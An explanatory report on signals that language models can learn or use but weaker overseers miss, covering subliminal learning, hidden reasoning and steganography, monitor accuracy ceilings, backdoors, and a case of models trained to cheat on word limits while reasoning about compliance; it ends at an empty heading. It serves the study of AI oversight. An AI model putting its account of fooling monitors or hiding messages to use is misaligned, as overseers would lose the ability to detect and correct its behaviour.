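# Signals a strong model can learn that its weaker overseers cannot detect

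## When a model can use a pattern that its overseer cannot see

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict what text comes next. Its developers check it mostly by inspecting its training data and reading its output. These checks depend on reviewers being able to see anything important in the material. But researchers have found cases where a pattern in text or data changes what a model does even though a careful reader finds nothing there. This matters for AI safety because people increasingly rely on weaker models, and on their own limited reading time, to check stronger models.

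A model can learn a preference for an animal from lists of numbers that contain no words. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) instructed Qwen2.5-7B, a small open language model from 2024, to love a particular animal, such as wolves. They then asked it to continue sequences such as 378, 232, 489, 550 with more random three-digit numbers, and discarded every reply that contained anything except numbers and separators. Next, they trained a fresh copy of the model, without the instruction about wolves, on 10,000 of the remaining replies. Before this training, 8.9% of the copy's answers to questions like "What is your favorite animal?" mentioned wolves. Afterwards, 50.4% did, at the most favourable setting the researchers tried under the model's default instructions.

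### Terms

A model's overseer is whoever checks its behaviour or supplies the feedback it trains on. The overseer can be a person, an ordinary program or another model. A monitor is an overseer whose job is only to read a model's output or data and flag problems. A signal here is any regularity in text, data or labels that can change what a model does.

In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a trait of a teacher model by training on data the teacher wrote, even though the content of the data has nothing to do with the trait. The teacher and student often come from the same base model, which is the trained network that fine-tuning, or further training, starts from.

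Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, the millions or billions of stored numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Changing all of them is expensive, so Nief and many others use LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. Where the base model has a weight matrix W₀, the fine-tuned model uses

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

where B and A are two thin matrices, r (the rank) is the number of columns in B and of rows in A, and α sets the size of the addition. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and a rank of 8, LoRA trains about 65,000 numbers in place of 16.8 million.

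Activations are the intermediate numbers that a model computes between input and output. Unlike the weights, they change with every input. Anyone with a copy of the model can record them, but they are usually hidden from people who only exchange messages with it over the internet.

Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer. Besides the answer, a monitor can then read this chain of thought. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) count reading it among the few practical tools for overseeing capable systems.

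### Undetectable to whom

Whether a signal is undetectable depends on who is looking for it, what they can inspect, and how much computing power they have. Cryptographers have long defined undetectability in these terms, and *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) applies their definitions to machine learning. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that some feature of the input, the trigger, switches on. The paper's example is a bank that buys a loan-approval model from a dishonest supplier. The bank may only be able to submit applications and see the decisions, or it may have the complete model, including its weights and training data. Goldwasser and colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a backdoor can escape either inspection if the bank has only a realistic amount of computing time. Their proof for a bank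 that can only submit applications applies to any classifier, but their proof for a bank with the complete model covers just two kinds of model, both far simpler than a language model.

The number lists show the same dependence in practice. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) took lists that Qwen2.5-7B had written under instructions to love one of four animals, and tried to recover the instruction. GPT-5.4-mini was given samples from the lists and a score for each of its guesses, but did not name the animal in any of 20 runs. The researchers' own method, SALVE, which uses Qwen's weights, named it in 18 of 20. SALVE searches for a string of vectors that makes Qwen predict the lists well when used in place of a written instruction, then has Qwen put those vectors into words.

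The trait was therefore detectable, but access to the model's weights helped only those who also had a suitable method. Six other techniques that also used the weights failed in every run, and several of them returned gibberish.

### Four ways to miss a signal

An overseer can miss a signal because the evidence is not in what the overseer sees. Suppose an assistant serves many customers and gives one of them another's delivery address. *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) points out that if the address is plausible, the conversation reads exactly as it would if the address were correct. Only a second run of the same request, with a different customer's data in the system, would expose the leak.

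Computation can also go unseen. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) placed meaningless filler, such as a fixed list of animal names, just before the model had to answer. Many of the 13 frontier models they tested became more accurate, by up to 13 percentage points. The filler was the same for every question, so reading it could not reveal what the model was working out. The tasks were artificial, and the researchers do not claim that a model could use filler to hide real misbehaviour from a monitor. In one model, Qwen3-235B, activations over the filler carried information about the correct answer, so an overseer who can read activations may have evidence that a reader of the text does not.

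An overseer may also see all the data but lack the key to read it, as with a cipher. With the number lists, the key is the model itself. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) describes the data as meaningless on its own but informative to a student that shares the teacher's arbitrary internal connections. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trace most of the effect to a steering vector, a single direction that shifts behaviour towards the trait when added to the activations. Different models represent the same concept along different directions, which would explain why the lists have so little effect on an unrelated model.

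In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) got traits to pass between small models with different starting weights, training data and even designs. The effect was far weaker than between models that share these features, so a student's ability to pick up its teacher's traits is a matter of degree.

A third possibility is that the overseer lacks the ability to use the pattern. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026) reports that when researchers gave one model's terse written reasoning to other models as an aid, strong models used almost all of it and weaker models used only part. The weaker models sometimes failed to give an answer that was already written in the text.

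Finally, an overseer can have the evidence, the key and the ability to detect a pattern, but not use them. Xu tested nine models as monitors on an obvious version of the leak, in which the assistant states the wrong kind of value, such as a blood type for a delivery address. The models included Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4o from 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4 from 2025. They averaged 60.9%, where guessing scores 50% and a 20-line program scored 100%. GPT-4o can presumably tell a blood type from an address, and Xu attributes most of the shortfall to the monitors not being told what to compare.

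Lacking a key is hard to separate from lacking ability, because enough work can sometimes recover a key. In *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails while it tracked a series of coin flips. Two Qwen2.5 models that did not have the code then read its notes. The longer the researchers made them think, the more often they worked out the code.

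A good code hides its pattern from anyone who lacks the key. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a strong pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short secret number, its seed, into a long string of digits. Anyone with the seed can predict every digit. Without it, no observer with realistic computing power, however clever, can tell the string from random digits.

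An overseer can miss a pattern for reasons other than lack of ability, so a stronger overseer will not always help. If a leak leaves no trace in the transcript, a stronger overseer reading the same transcript cannot see it either. A stronger overseer may even do worse than a weaker one. In another experiment, Anwar and Piskorz's group fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to write its reasoning in a cipher, and found that ordinary GPT-4.1 got more out of the enciphered reasoning than GPT-5 did. They suspect that ordinary GPT-4.1 benefited from its similarity to the fine-tuned model, though they also mention that GPT-5 may have had stricter guardrails.

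### The argument for concern

The case for taking all this seriously as a safety problem has four premises.

1. Some signals change what a model does although its overseer, looking in good faith, misses them.
2. Models can acquire such signals, or learn to produce them.
3. Training, or the incentives it creates, leads models to use them.
4. The oversight that developers rely on rests on observations that miss them.

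If all four hold, a developer can inspect a model carefully, find nothing wrong and release it with behaviour that nobody chose. This can happen even when the model has no intention to deceive, as was the case for the student in the wolf experiment.

The number lists are good evidence that such signals exist, though they may depend on laboratory conditions. Nief and colleagues found that the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of a LoRA addition, and that it mostly faded when the model's standing instructions differed between training and testing. They conclude that it is a fragile artifact. However, Tang and colleagues did get transfer while training all the weights in Pythia-160M, a far smaller model from 2023. Fragility of this kind makes accidents less likely, but it doesn't refute the claim that such signals exist, since somebody who wanted the effect could look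 for the settings that produce it. An easy inspection that reliably found every signal strong enough to matter would seriously weaken the premise. SALVE is a step toward such an inspection for one family of signals.

Models appear able to learn to hide messages, but it is less clear that they can learn to hide reasoning. *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel, 2026) compared two tasks. In one, a model had to conceal a message it already had inside innocent-looking text. In the other, it had to carry out a step-by-step calculation inside such text, using the hidden steps as it went. Models readily learned to conceal messages. Most failed at concealed calculation unless the researchers fine-tuned them on worked examples, and some failed even then. The exception was a cover task that left the writer many arbitrary choices, where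 concealed calculation appeared under every training method the researchers tried. If failures like these persisted in stronger models under heavier training, they would be strong evidence against the idea that models can learn to hide their reasoning.

The evidence is hardest to interpret for the claim about training and incentives. Schulz and colleagues note that nobody has yet observed concealed reasoning in a production model. This is some evidence against the claim, but weaker than it would be if the behaviour were easy to see. They offer three possible explanations: current training puts little direct pressure on models to hide their reasoning, models have limited control over what they write in their reasoning, or the skill is hard to learn. The first could change with the next training recipe. Stronger evidence against the claim would come from production models that had trained under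 realistic pressure and then passed tests proven to catch planted signals.

There is evidence that a model's written reasoning can stop matching its behaviour even without any pressure to hide. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, trained gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron 3 Nano with rewards that contradicted the stated task. In one task, the prompt set a word limit, but answers that exceeded it were rewarded. The models learned to write up to three times the limit while still reasoning about how to stay within it. Across three such tasks, a monitor flagged only 18% of the cases in which the model cheated. However, the monitor saw only the task and the reasoning, not the final answer, and a simple word counter would have caught every overlong answer. The result therefore supports the premise that training can produce this mismatch,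 but it is weaker evidence that oversight in general would fail.

The remaining premise, about what overseers observe, is a claim about practice, so it can be true of one developer and false of another. Evidence that the observations can be repaired counts against it. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar and colleagues first trained gpt-oss-120b to reason more briefly, as developers do to save money. On graduate-level science questions, a judge's score for how complete and readable the reasoning was fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. Further training, which rewarded reasoning that was informative about the answer, recovered 56% of the loss and kept 80% of the reduction in length. Yan and Hewitt also had some success. They had another model infer a description of the flawed reward from the training runs, then added that description to the training prompts. The monitor's scores rose by 24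 or 42 points on average, depending on the measure.

Checks that work without anyone recognising the signal would also count against it. According to Anwar and colleagues' paper on steganography, Anthropic was the only leading developer that had publicly reported testing for encoded reasoning as of April 2026. The company has one model reword another's reasoning, fine-tunes the base model separately on the original and reworded text, and compares the results. If the model learns more from the original, its wording may have carried something beyond its plain meaning. But some codes survive rewording, and rewording can also damage honest reasoning, so a difference between the results, or the lack of one, is only weak evidence.

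Repairs of this kind either add information to the text or use evidence outside it. Some cases cannot be fixed for an overseer who has only the text. If a customer's conversation would read the same with a stranger's plausible address as with the correct one, a monitor that sees only that conversation can do no better than chance at telling whether the address is correct.

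## What the best possible monitor could catch, and what a real one misses

A monitor reads a record, such as the transcript of one conversation, and either approves or blocks it. It may make the wrong decision because it uses the record poorly or because the record lacks the information it needs. A short proof helps distinguish these causes by establishing a limit on the best any monitor could do from the record alone.

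### The ceiling

Suppose clean behaviour produces records with probabilities P₀, and violating behaviour, such as leaking another customer's address, produces them with probabilities P₁. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of clean records that the monitor approves and the share of violating records that it blocks. A monitor that decides by coin toss or approves everything scores 50%.

The total variation distance (TV) between P₀ and P₁ is the largest difference between their probabilities for any one event. It is 0 if the two are identical and 1 if no record can come from both. It equals half the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all possible records. Suppose a clean assistant thanks the customer in 60% of its replies, a leaking one does so in 40%, and their replies are otherwise alike. The probabilities of thanking and of not thanking each differ by 0.2, so TV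 is half of 0.4, or 0.2.

The ceiling is

balanced accuracy ≤ 1/2 + TV/2

and the proof takes three steps.

1. Let A be the set of records that the monitor approves. It approves a clean record with probability P₀(A) and blocks a violating one with probability 1 − P₁(A).
2. The average of these is 1/2 + [P₀(A) − P₁(A)]/2.
3. "The record is in A" is an event, so the difference in the brackets cannot exceed TV.

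A monitor reaches the ceiling by approving exactly the records that are more likely under clean behaviour. In the example, it approves replies that thank the customer, blocks the rest, and scores 60%. Adding randomness doesn't help, because a monitor that sometimes guesses scores an average of the scores of several fixed monitors.

Xu applies the bound to AI monitors and notes that the inequality itself is classical. The proof makes no assumption about the monitor's intelligence, so the ceiling holds for any human or AI monitor, including future models. The bound gives equal weight to clean and violating records, although they are not equally common in real traffic. A monitor that blocks 90% of leaks and 10% of clean conversations has a balanced accuracy of 90%, but if one conversation in 1,000 contains a leak, more than 99% of the conversations the monitor blocks are clean.

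An older result in computer security shows that a single record can never prove a leak, because for any record one can describe an honest system and a leaking system that would both produce it. Xu warns against treating this as a proof that TV is 0. Two actual systems may usually produce different records, and a monitor can then do much better than chance without proof.

### Where the missing accuracy goes

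The oversight gap is the ceiling minus the monitor's actual score. If TV is 0, a monitor that scores 50% has no oversight gap, because no monitor could score higher. If TV is 0.5, the ceiling is 75%, so the same score leaves a gap of 25 points.

Part of that gap may come from facts the monitor lacks. To isolate this part, Xu considers a class of monitors, such as all monitors that know roughly what an address looks like but have never seen the company's customer database. These monitors can pick out only some sets of records. The accessible TV is the largest value of P₀(A) − P₁(A) over the sets A they can pick out. By the same proof, the best monitor in the class scores 1/2 plus half the accessible TV.

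Suppose that TV is 0.8, the accessible TV is 0.5, and a monitor scores 65%. The best possible monitor would score 90%, and the best one in this monitor's class would score 75%. The monitor's 35-point shortfall from a perfect score then has three parts: 10 points that no monitor could recover, 15 that only a monitor outside its class could recover, and 10 that a better monitor in its class could recover.

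| Part of the shortfall | How to calculate it | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Irreducible | 1/2 − TV/2 | 10 points |
| Knowledge | (TV − accessible TV)/2 | 15 points |
| Utilisation | 1/2 + accessible TV/2 − accuracy | 10 points |

The oversight gap here is 25 points, the sum of the knowledge and utilisation losses. A developer could recover up to 10 points by getting the monitor to use what it already knows, and another 15 by supplying the missing facts. A further 10 points of loss are irreducible without different evidence, such as a second run of the same request.

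The choice of which monitors to include in the class determines how much of the oversight gap counts as a loss of knowledge, but doesn't change the gap's total size. Suppose a monitor fails because nobody told it that customer numbers beginning with 9 belong to staff. The loss is one of knowledge if the class contains only monitors without that fact, but one of utilisation if the class contains every monitor that a developer could build by rewriting the instructions.

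Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, divide the shortfall differently. Their monitor reads a model's written reasoning but not its final output, and has to say whether the output has some property, such as being code that cheats on its tests. The information gap measures how badly the monitor predicts the output from the reasoning. The elicitation error measures how badly it would judge the output even if it had it. They prove that

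shortfall below the best possible monitor ≤ √(2 × (information gap + elicitation error))

where both errors are KL divergences, a standard measure of how poorly one distribution stands in for another. This formula only limits the shortfall, whereas Xu's three parts add up to it exactly, and the limit is loose. If each error were as small as 0.01, the formula would still allow a shortfall of 20 points.

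Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation error to be the larger problem at present, because current models have little ability to reason in hidden form. If a model learned to do so, the information gap could become the larger problem. Using the model as its own monitor would remove the information gap by definition, but the developer would then depend on the honesty of the model under suspicion.

The same paper proves that reasoning can be informative about the output and still be useless to a monitor. If a model reasons only about what to name the variables in a program, its reasoning helps predict the program but reveals nothing about whether the program cheats. How much a monitor can gain from reading the reasoning depends on how much the reasoning reveals about cheating.

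### How far real monitors fall short

Measuring an oversight gap requires knowing TV, which is very hard to determine for ordinary conversations. Xu therefore built artificial conversations for which TV is known exactly. In each of 40 scenarios, a user asks an assistant for a personal detail, such as a delivery address, and the assistant states a value. A program draws two values from a pool of four equally plausible ones and tosses a coin to decide which belongs to the user and which to a stranger. The assistant states the user's value in a clean record and the stranger's in a leak. Because of the coin toss, every value is as likely to appear in a clean record as in a leak, so TV is 0.

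The program can then make some leaks visible. With a chosen probability, it takes the stranger's value from the pool for a different detail, so the assistant might give "O+" as a delivery address. No value belongs to two pools, so a mismatch can only come from a leak, and TV equals the chosen probability. As that probability goes from 0 to 1, the ceiling rises in a straight line from 50% to 100%. A 20-line program that checks whether the value belongs to the right pool reached the ceiling at every probability tested.

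In an earlier version without the coin toss, Xu wrote the pairs of values by hand, and two frontier models judged all 40 scenarios impossible to decide from one record. But in 25 of the 28 pairs that had a natural order, the stranger's value was the larger or later one, so a monitor could beat chance by treating large values as suspicious. Three of the paper's findings no longer held after Xu fixed this, including one that reasoning made monitors worse.

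With TV at 0, the nine language model monitors averaged about 50%, the best possible result. With TV at 1, where the leak was obvious, they averaged 60.9%, which was 39 points below the ceiling. The best monitor reached 70%, and the nine oversight gaps ranged from 30 to 49 points. Several monitors gave almost the same verdict regardless of what they read.

In another test with TV at 0, Xu let the models answer "cannot verify", which was always the right response. They gave that answer 12.6% of the time. Llama-3.1-8B approved 98% of the leaks, while Claude Sonnet 4 blocked 81% of the clean records.

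Much of the loss with TV at 1 disappeared when the instructions named what to check. Xu told seven of the models to ask whether the stated value was of the right kind for the requested detail. Their average rose from 58.9% to 83.8%, which closed 61% of the gap to 100%. With TV at 0, the same instruction left them at chance, as the bound requires. Most of the original loss was therefore a failure of utilisation, since the models could recognise a mismatch but had not looked for one. Xu has no explanation for the remaining 16.2 points, which could reflect limited capability or another missing instruction.

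For comparison, Xu constructed a leak with almost pure knowledge loss. The leak always showed one particular value from the correct pool, which clean records never showed. TV is again 1, but only someone who knows which value to look for can use it. The models averaged 49.8%, and the lookup program also did no better than chance.

More capable models did not clearly do better. The rank correlation between capability and performance was 0.15, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the two rankings match exactly. But with only nine models, the correlation would have to reach about 0.7 to be statistically significant at the usual threshold, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect. The models tested are also much less capable than those of late 2026.

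The paper's title nevertheless states that what monitors miss "is not capability". That fairly describes most of the loss on this leak, and the main evidence is the experiment with the added instruction. But telling a blood type from an address takes so little skill that capability was unlikely to be the obstacle. Strong monitors might well catch a subtler signal that weak ones miss.

### Why training can extract what reading cannot

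The ceiling applies to a monitor that judges one record at a time. A large collection of records can reveal a difference that is practically invisible in any one of them, and a model in training learns from the whole collection.

Suppose an observer is trying to tell a fair coin from one that lands heads 51% of the time. For a single toss, the total variation distance (TV) between the two coins is 0.01, so the best strategy, guessing "biased" after heads and "fair" after tails, is right 50.5% of the time. In 10,000 tosses, the fair coin lands heads about 5,000 times and the biased one about 5,100 times, each with a standard deviation of about 50. Guessing "biased" whenever there are more than 5,050 heads is then right about 84% of the time.

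| Number of tosses | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50.5% |
| 100 | 54% |
| 10,000 | 84% |
| 40,000 | 98% |

This doesn't contradict the bound. Tulsiani (2025) points out in the lecture notes *Information and Coding Theory* that a series of tosses can be treated as a single draw from a distribution over whole series. The bound rises with the length of the series because TV between these distributions grows. TV grows because the expected difference in heads increases in proportion to the number of tosses, while the scatter increases only with its square root.

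A bias half as large therefore takes four times as many tosses to find. If the biased coin lands heads with probability 1/2 + ε, Tulsiani proves that any test needs at least 8/(25ε²) tosses to identify both the fair coin and the biased coin correctly 90% of the time. For the 51% coin, that minimum is 3,200 tosses, but counting heads takes about 16,400.

Fine-tuning pools its data in a roughly similar way. The student in the wolf experiment trained on 10,000 replies, and each batch shifted its weights slightly. Shifts in random directions tend to cancel out, while a slight bias that the replies share adds up. A reviewer who judges each list of numbers on its own is like someone who sees a single coin toss. The analogy is loose, because lists of numbers can differ in many more ways than coin tosses can, and nobody designed fine-tuning as a statistical test.

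A monitor can pool records too. A simple program that counts heads over 10,000 tosses will detect a biased coin better than an expert who sees only one toss. But the program has to count the right thing. Among a million fair coins, about 23,000 would land heads at least 5,100 times in 10,000 tosses, so one slightly biased coin among them would not stand out. Someone who searches number lists for an unknown trait faces a similar problem, because there are so many statistics to try. A student that shares the teacher's starting weights may not need to search. If a steering vector explains the effect, the bias in the data already lies along a direction that the student's computation uses.

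Detection is even harder if the overseer doesn't know what clean data looks like and has to estimate that too. Xu notes that the number of samples needed then also grows with the number of different records that could occur. Reducing each record to one relevant detail keeps the number of possibilities small, but the overseer then misses anything that shows up elsewhere in the record.

### Differences that no efficient test can find

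Anyone who can count can tell the two coins apart after enough tosses. But cryptography relies on differences that more data doesn't help to detect, because finding them would take an unrealistic amount of computation.

Two distributions are computationally indistinguishable if no efficient program can tell them apart noticeably better than by guessing. The idea comes from work in 1982 by Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali and by Andrew Yao. Goldreich (1990), in *A Note on Computational Indistinguishability*, defines it for two families of distributions, Xₙ and Yₙ, where n sets the size of the problem, such as the length of a secret key. For every efficient program D that answers 0 or 1, and every positive constant c,

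|Pr[D(Xₙ) = 1] − Pr[D(Yₙ) = 1]| < 1/nᶜ

once n is large enough. A program is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

The left-hand side is the difference P₀(A) − P₁(A) from the proof of the ceiling, except that A must now be a set that an efficient program can pick out. In the three-part split, the class of monitors is all efficient programs. TV may be close to 1 while the accessible TV is almost 0. The best possible monitor would then score almost 100% and every practical monitor about 50%, and nearly all of that difference would count as a knowledge loss.

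A pseudorandom generator that turns a 128-bit seed into a 1,000-bit string would produce output that an observer with unlimited time could tell from random bits, but one with realistic computing power could not. The generator has at most 2¹²⁸ possible outputs, out of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings of that length, so a truly random string is almost never one of them. The unlimited observer could run the generator on every seed and check whether the string comes out. At a billion seeds a second, that would take about 10²² years. Finzi and colleagues give an equivalent definition, in which an efficient program that has seen the string so far cannot guess the next bit noticeably better than chance.

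Collecting more strings would not help, by an argument Goldreich uses. Suppose an efficient program could tell 1,000 samples of X from 1,000 samples of Y, answering 1 with probability 0.75 in one case and 0.25 in the other. If the X samples are replaced with Y samples one at a time, the probability moves by 0.5 over the 1,000 replacements, so at least one replacement moves it by 0.0005 or more. A second program could put one unknown sample in that position and generate the other 999 itself, which would give it an advantage of at least 0.0005 from a single sample. That advantage is tiny, but as n grows an advantage of this kind shrinks too slowly to satisfy the definition of indistinguishability, so X and Y cannot have been indistinguishable.

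Many pairs of distributions fall between the coins and the generator, in that an efficient test can find some of their differences but not others. *Characterizing the Distinguishability of Product Distributions through Multicalibration* (2024) calculates how many samples an efficient test needs for such a pair. It replaces each distribution with a substitute that no efficient test can tell from the original. The number of samples needed is then, up to a constant factor, one over the square of the Hellinger distance (a relative of TV) between the substitutes. If the originals are far apart but the substitutes are close, an efficient monitor needs far more records than one with unlimited computing power.

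All this rests on the unproved assumption that pseudorandom generators exist. Goldreich proved that they exist if and only if there are pairs of distributions that differ substantially but look the same to every efficient test, provided that an efficient program can produce samples from both. Language models fit this condition because they are programs that produce samples. A proof that pseudorandom generators exist would also settle the P versus NP problem, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow believes the answer is no but does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime, he writes in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a December post on the blog Computational Complexity. He also notes that a fast general method for solving such problems would break cryptography.

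Assumptions of this type sometimes fail. In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof that the exponential time hypothesis is false. The hypothesis held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a certain type of logical formula, grows exponentially with the number of variables. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that the new algorithm does not speed up other famous hard problems, such as finding the shortest tour through a list of cities. Its running time still grows faster than any fixed power of the number of variables, so it does not rule out pseudorandom generators.

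Neither a strong nor a weak observer can recover a long seed, but a shorter one may be within reach of only the strong observer. A 40-bit seed has about 1.1 trillion possible values. An observer who can test a billion a second gets through them in 18 minutes, while one who can test a thousand a second needs 35 years. The faster observer can therefore find structure in a string that looks random to the slower one, a difference that measures of usable information try to quantify. The slower observer could close this gap by buying more computing power or learning a shortcut that avoids the full search.

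## Hidden messages and how to measure them

People without the seed can't detect the structure in a string of pseudorandom digits, but they may still wonder what the string is for. Avoiding that suspicion requires steganography, which hides a message inside innocent-looking content so that its presence goes unnoticed.

The cryptographer Gustavus Simmons described the standard version of the problem in 1983. Two prisoners, Alice and Bob, want to plan an escape, but the warden watches the only channel between them. If he finds a cipher or a code, he puts both in solitary confinement. So their messages must carry the plan but read like ordinary messages between prisoners. The warden is what this report calls a monitor.

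Some wardens alter messages as well as read them. During the Second World War, postal censors sometimes deleted innocent-looking sentences at random in case they carried a hidden message, according to *Provably Secure Steganography* (Hopper, Langford and von Ahn, 2002). Anthropic tests for encoded reasoning in a similar way, by rewording what a model wrote.

### Ciphers, jargon and odd wording

Encryption hides a message's meaning but not its existence. In the experiment mentioned earlier, GPT-4.1 wrote its reasoning in a cipher, and any reader would have noticed the gibberish.

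Private jargon is a less clear case of steganography. A reader who sees "Sun" and "Moon" in notes about coin flips can tell that the words stand for something, and can probably guess what. People who work together develop shorthand like this without wanting to hide anything. The shorthand becomes steganography only if the text passes for ordinary writing about something else.

Odd wording may carry no hidden message, because training can leave behind peculiar phrases that do nothing. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, sometimes used strange words in its reasoning. Anwar and colleagues, in their paper on steganography, consider it unclear whether this was harmless or an attempt at encoding. Odd wording is therefore weak evidence of a hidden message. Since a well-hidden message looks normal, ordinary wording also does little to rule one out.

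### How well a message is hidden

Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treated the warden's task as telling two distributions apart. Innocent messages have probabilities P₀, and messages with something hidden in them have probabilities P₁. He measured security by the relative entropy between the two, which is another name for KL divergence:

D(P₀‖P₁) = Σ P₀(x) ln[P₀(x)/P₁(x)]

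The sum runs over all possible messages x, and the natural logarithm puts D in units called nats. A system is ε-secure if D is at most ε. If D is 0, the two distributions are identical and the system is perfectly secure.

Pinsker's inequality converts relative entropy into a limit on the total variation distance (TV):

TV ≤ √(D/2)

If D is 0.02 nats, Pinsker's inequality limits TV to at most √0.01, or 0.1. No monitor can then have a balanced accuracy above 1/2 + TV/2, or 55%. Pinsker's bound on TV can be close to exact. For the assistant that thanks customers in 60% of its clean replies and 40% of its leaking ones, D is 0.081 nats, which gives a TV of at most 0.201. The true value is 0.2.

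The 55% limit applies to a single message. Relative entropy adds up over independent messages, so 25 of them bring the total to 0.5 nats and raise the limit to 75%. After 100 messages, the inequality no longer rules out a perfect monitor. The limit stays at 50% for any number of messages only under perfect security, where each message adds zero relative entropy.

Perfect security requires a sender to reproduce the distribution of innocent messages exactly. In Quanta Magazine's *Secret Messages Can Hide in AI-Generated Media* (2023), Cachin says this is infeasible for text that people write. A language model's text is different because it comes from probabilities that a computer can calculate. The article reports that Samuel Sokota, Christian Schroeder de Witt and their colleagues had found a practical way to hide messages in machine-generated text with perfect security. Their scheme relies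 on a separate program to control how the text is generated, so it doesn't show that a model could do the same unaided.

Cachin's definition allows the warden unlimited computing power. Hopper and colleagues replaced it with one for a warden who has a realistic amount, and defined security through a game:

1. The warden draws as many innocent messages as it likes, each following on from any earlier exchange.
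2. It submits texts of its choice to a sealed box. The box either uses a secret key to hide each text in a message, or ignores the text and returns an innocent message of the same length.
3. The warden guesses which kind of box it has.

The warden's advantage is

|Pr[guesses "hiding" when the box hides] − Pr[guesses "hiding" when it does not]|

and a system is secure if every efficient warden's advantage is negligible. This is computational indistinguishability again, with the warden as the test. The warden is in a strong position, since it may know the method and even chooses the hidden texts. It lacks only the key.

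Hopper and colleagues proved that secure systems exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. One-way functions exist exactly when pseudorandom generators do. The proof also assumes a perfect supply of innocent messages, from which the sender can draw independently at any point in a conversation. The researchers warn that a human may be unable to provide this, and that a real warden would exploit this. In the journal version, Hopper, von Ahn and Langford proved that one-way functions and the ability to sample innocent messages are also necessary.

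### No certified sample of innocent reasoning

Both definitions compare suspect text with innocent text. A prison warden can collect letters from other prisoners, but an overseer who suspects a model of hiding something in its reasoning has no such collection. Anwar and colleagues call this problem circular, because to build the collection the overseer would already have to be able to tell innocent reasoning from steganographic reasoning, which is what the collection is for.

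Reasoning from a different model is a poor substitute, because what counts as normal varies between models and training methods. Reasoning from an earlier stage of the same model has a similar weakness, because training changes a model's style for many legitimate reasons, so a difference between the stages would prove little. Researchers often instead ask another model whether the reasoning looks suspicious or illegible, but that mostly catches odd wording.

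Even a perfect sample would not expose a perfectly secure hidden message, because text carrying one would be statistically identical to ordinary text. Vaikuntanathan and Zamir (2026), in *Undetectable Conversations Between AI Agents via Pseudorandom Noise-Resilient Key Exchange*, proved under cryptographic assumptions that auditing transcripts alone cannot rule out covert coordination between AI agents.

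### The steganographic gap

People usually hide a message to achieve something. Alice and Bob want to escape, and if their letters work, the two will eventually do something they could not have done without the letters. Anwar and colleagues therefore propose measuring what a text enables its reader to do, instead of how it looks.

Their measure starts from usable information, a concept they adapt from *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020). Let X be a task, such as a maths question, and Z the suspect text. A decoder is any procedure that turns X, with or without Z, into an answer, and u scores the answer, for example with 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. An agent has a class V of decoders that it is able to carry out. Then

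- U(X) is the best average score that any decoder in V achieves from the task alone,
- U(X, Z) is the best average score that any decoder in V achieves from the task and the text, and
- I = U(X, Z) − U(X) is the usable information in the text for that agent and task.

In classical information theory, encrypting a text removes none of its information, and processing can't add any. But encryption can reduce a text's usable information to zero, and deciphering can restore it. Usable information can't be negative, because an agent can always ignore a text that doesn't help. If a monitor is scored on its accuracy at telling clean records from violating ones, and the two are equally common, its usable information is half its accessible TV.

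The measure compares two agents. The receiver can decode whatever the text may hide. The sentinel is a trusted agent of similar ability that doesn't know the code. The steganographic gap is

Δ = I(receiver) − I(sentinel)

and the normalised gap is

Δ / I(receiver) = 1 − I(sentinel) / I(receiver)

Suppose a text raises the receiver's accuracy from 50% to 90% and the sentinel's from 50% to 60%. The receiver gains 40 points and the sentinel 10, so the gap is 30 points. The normalised gap is 30/40, or 0.75, which means the sentinel misses three quarters of the benefit the receiver gets from the text.

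The normalised gap can exaggerate small effects. If a text helps the receiver by one point and the sentinel not at all, the normalised gap is 1, the same as for a text that makes the receiver's answers perfect without helping the sentinel. It is best to report the unnormalised gap as well.

Anwar and colleagues prove that Cachin's definition is a special case of theirs. If the task is to say whether a text hides something, the receiver always knows the answer, and the sentinel has unlimited computing power, then the normalised gap is 1 − TV. A relative entropy of 0.02 nats then corresponds to a normalised gap of at least 0.9. The proof doesn't give an overseer a detector, because scoring this task requires knowing which texts hide something.

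The steganographic gap can also be positive when the text looks suspicious. Openly enciphered reasoning, for example, produces a positive gap even though any warden would notice the cipher. The gap therefore measures how much content the sentinel cannot recover, whether the cause is encryption, jargon or steganography in the strict sense.

### What the experiments found

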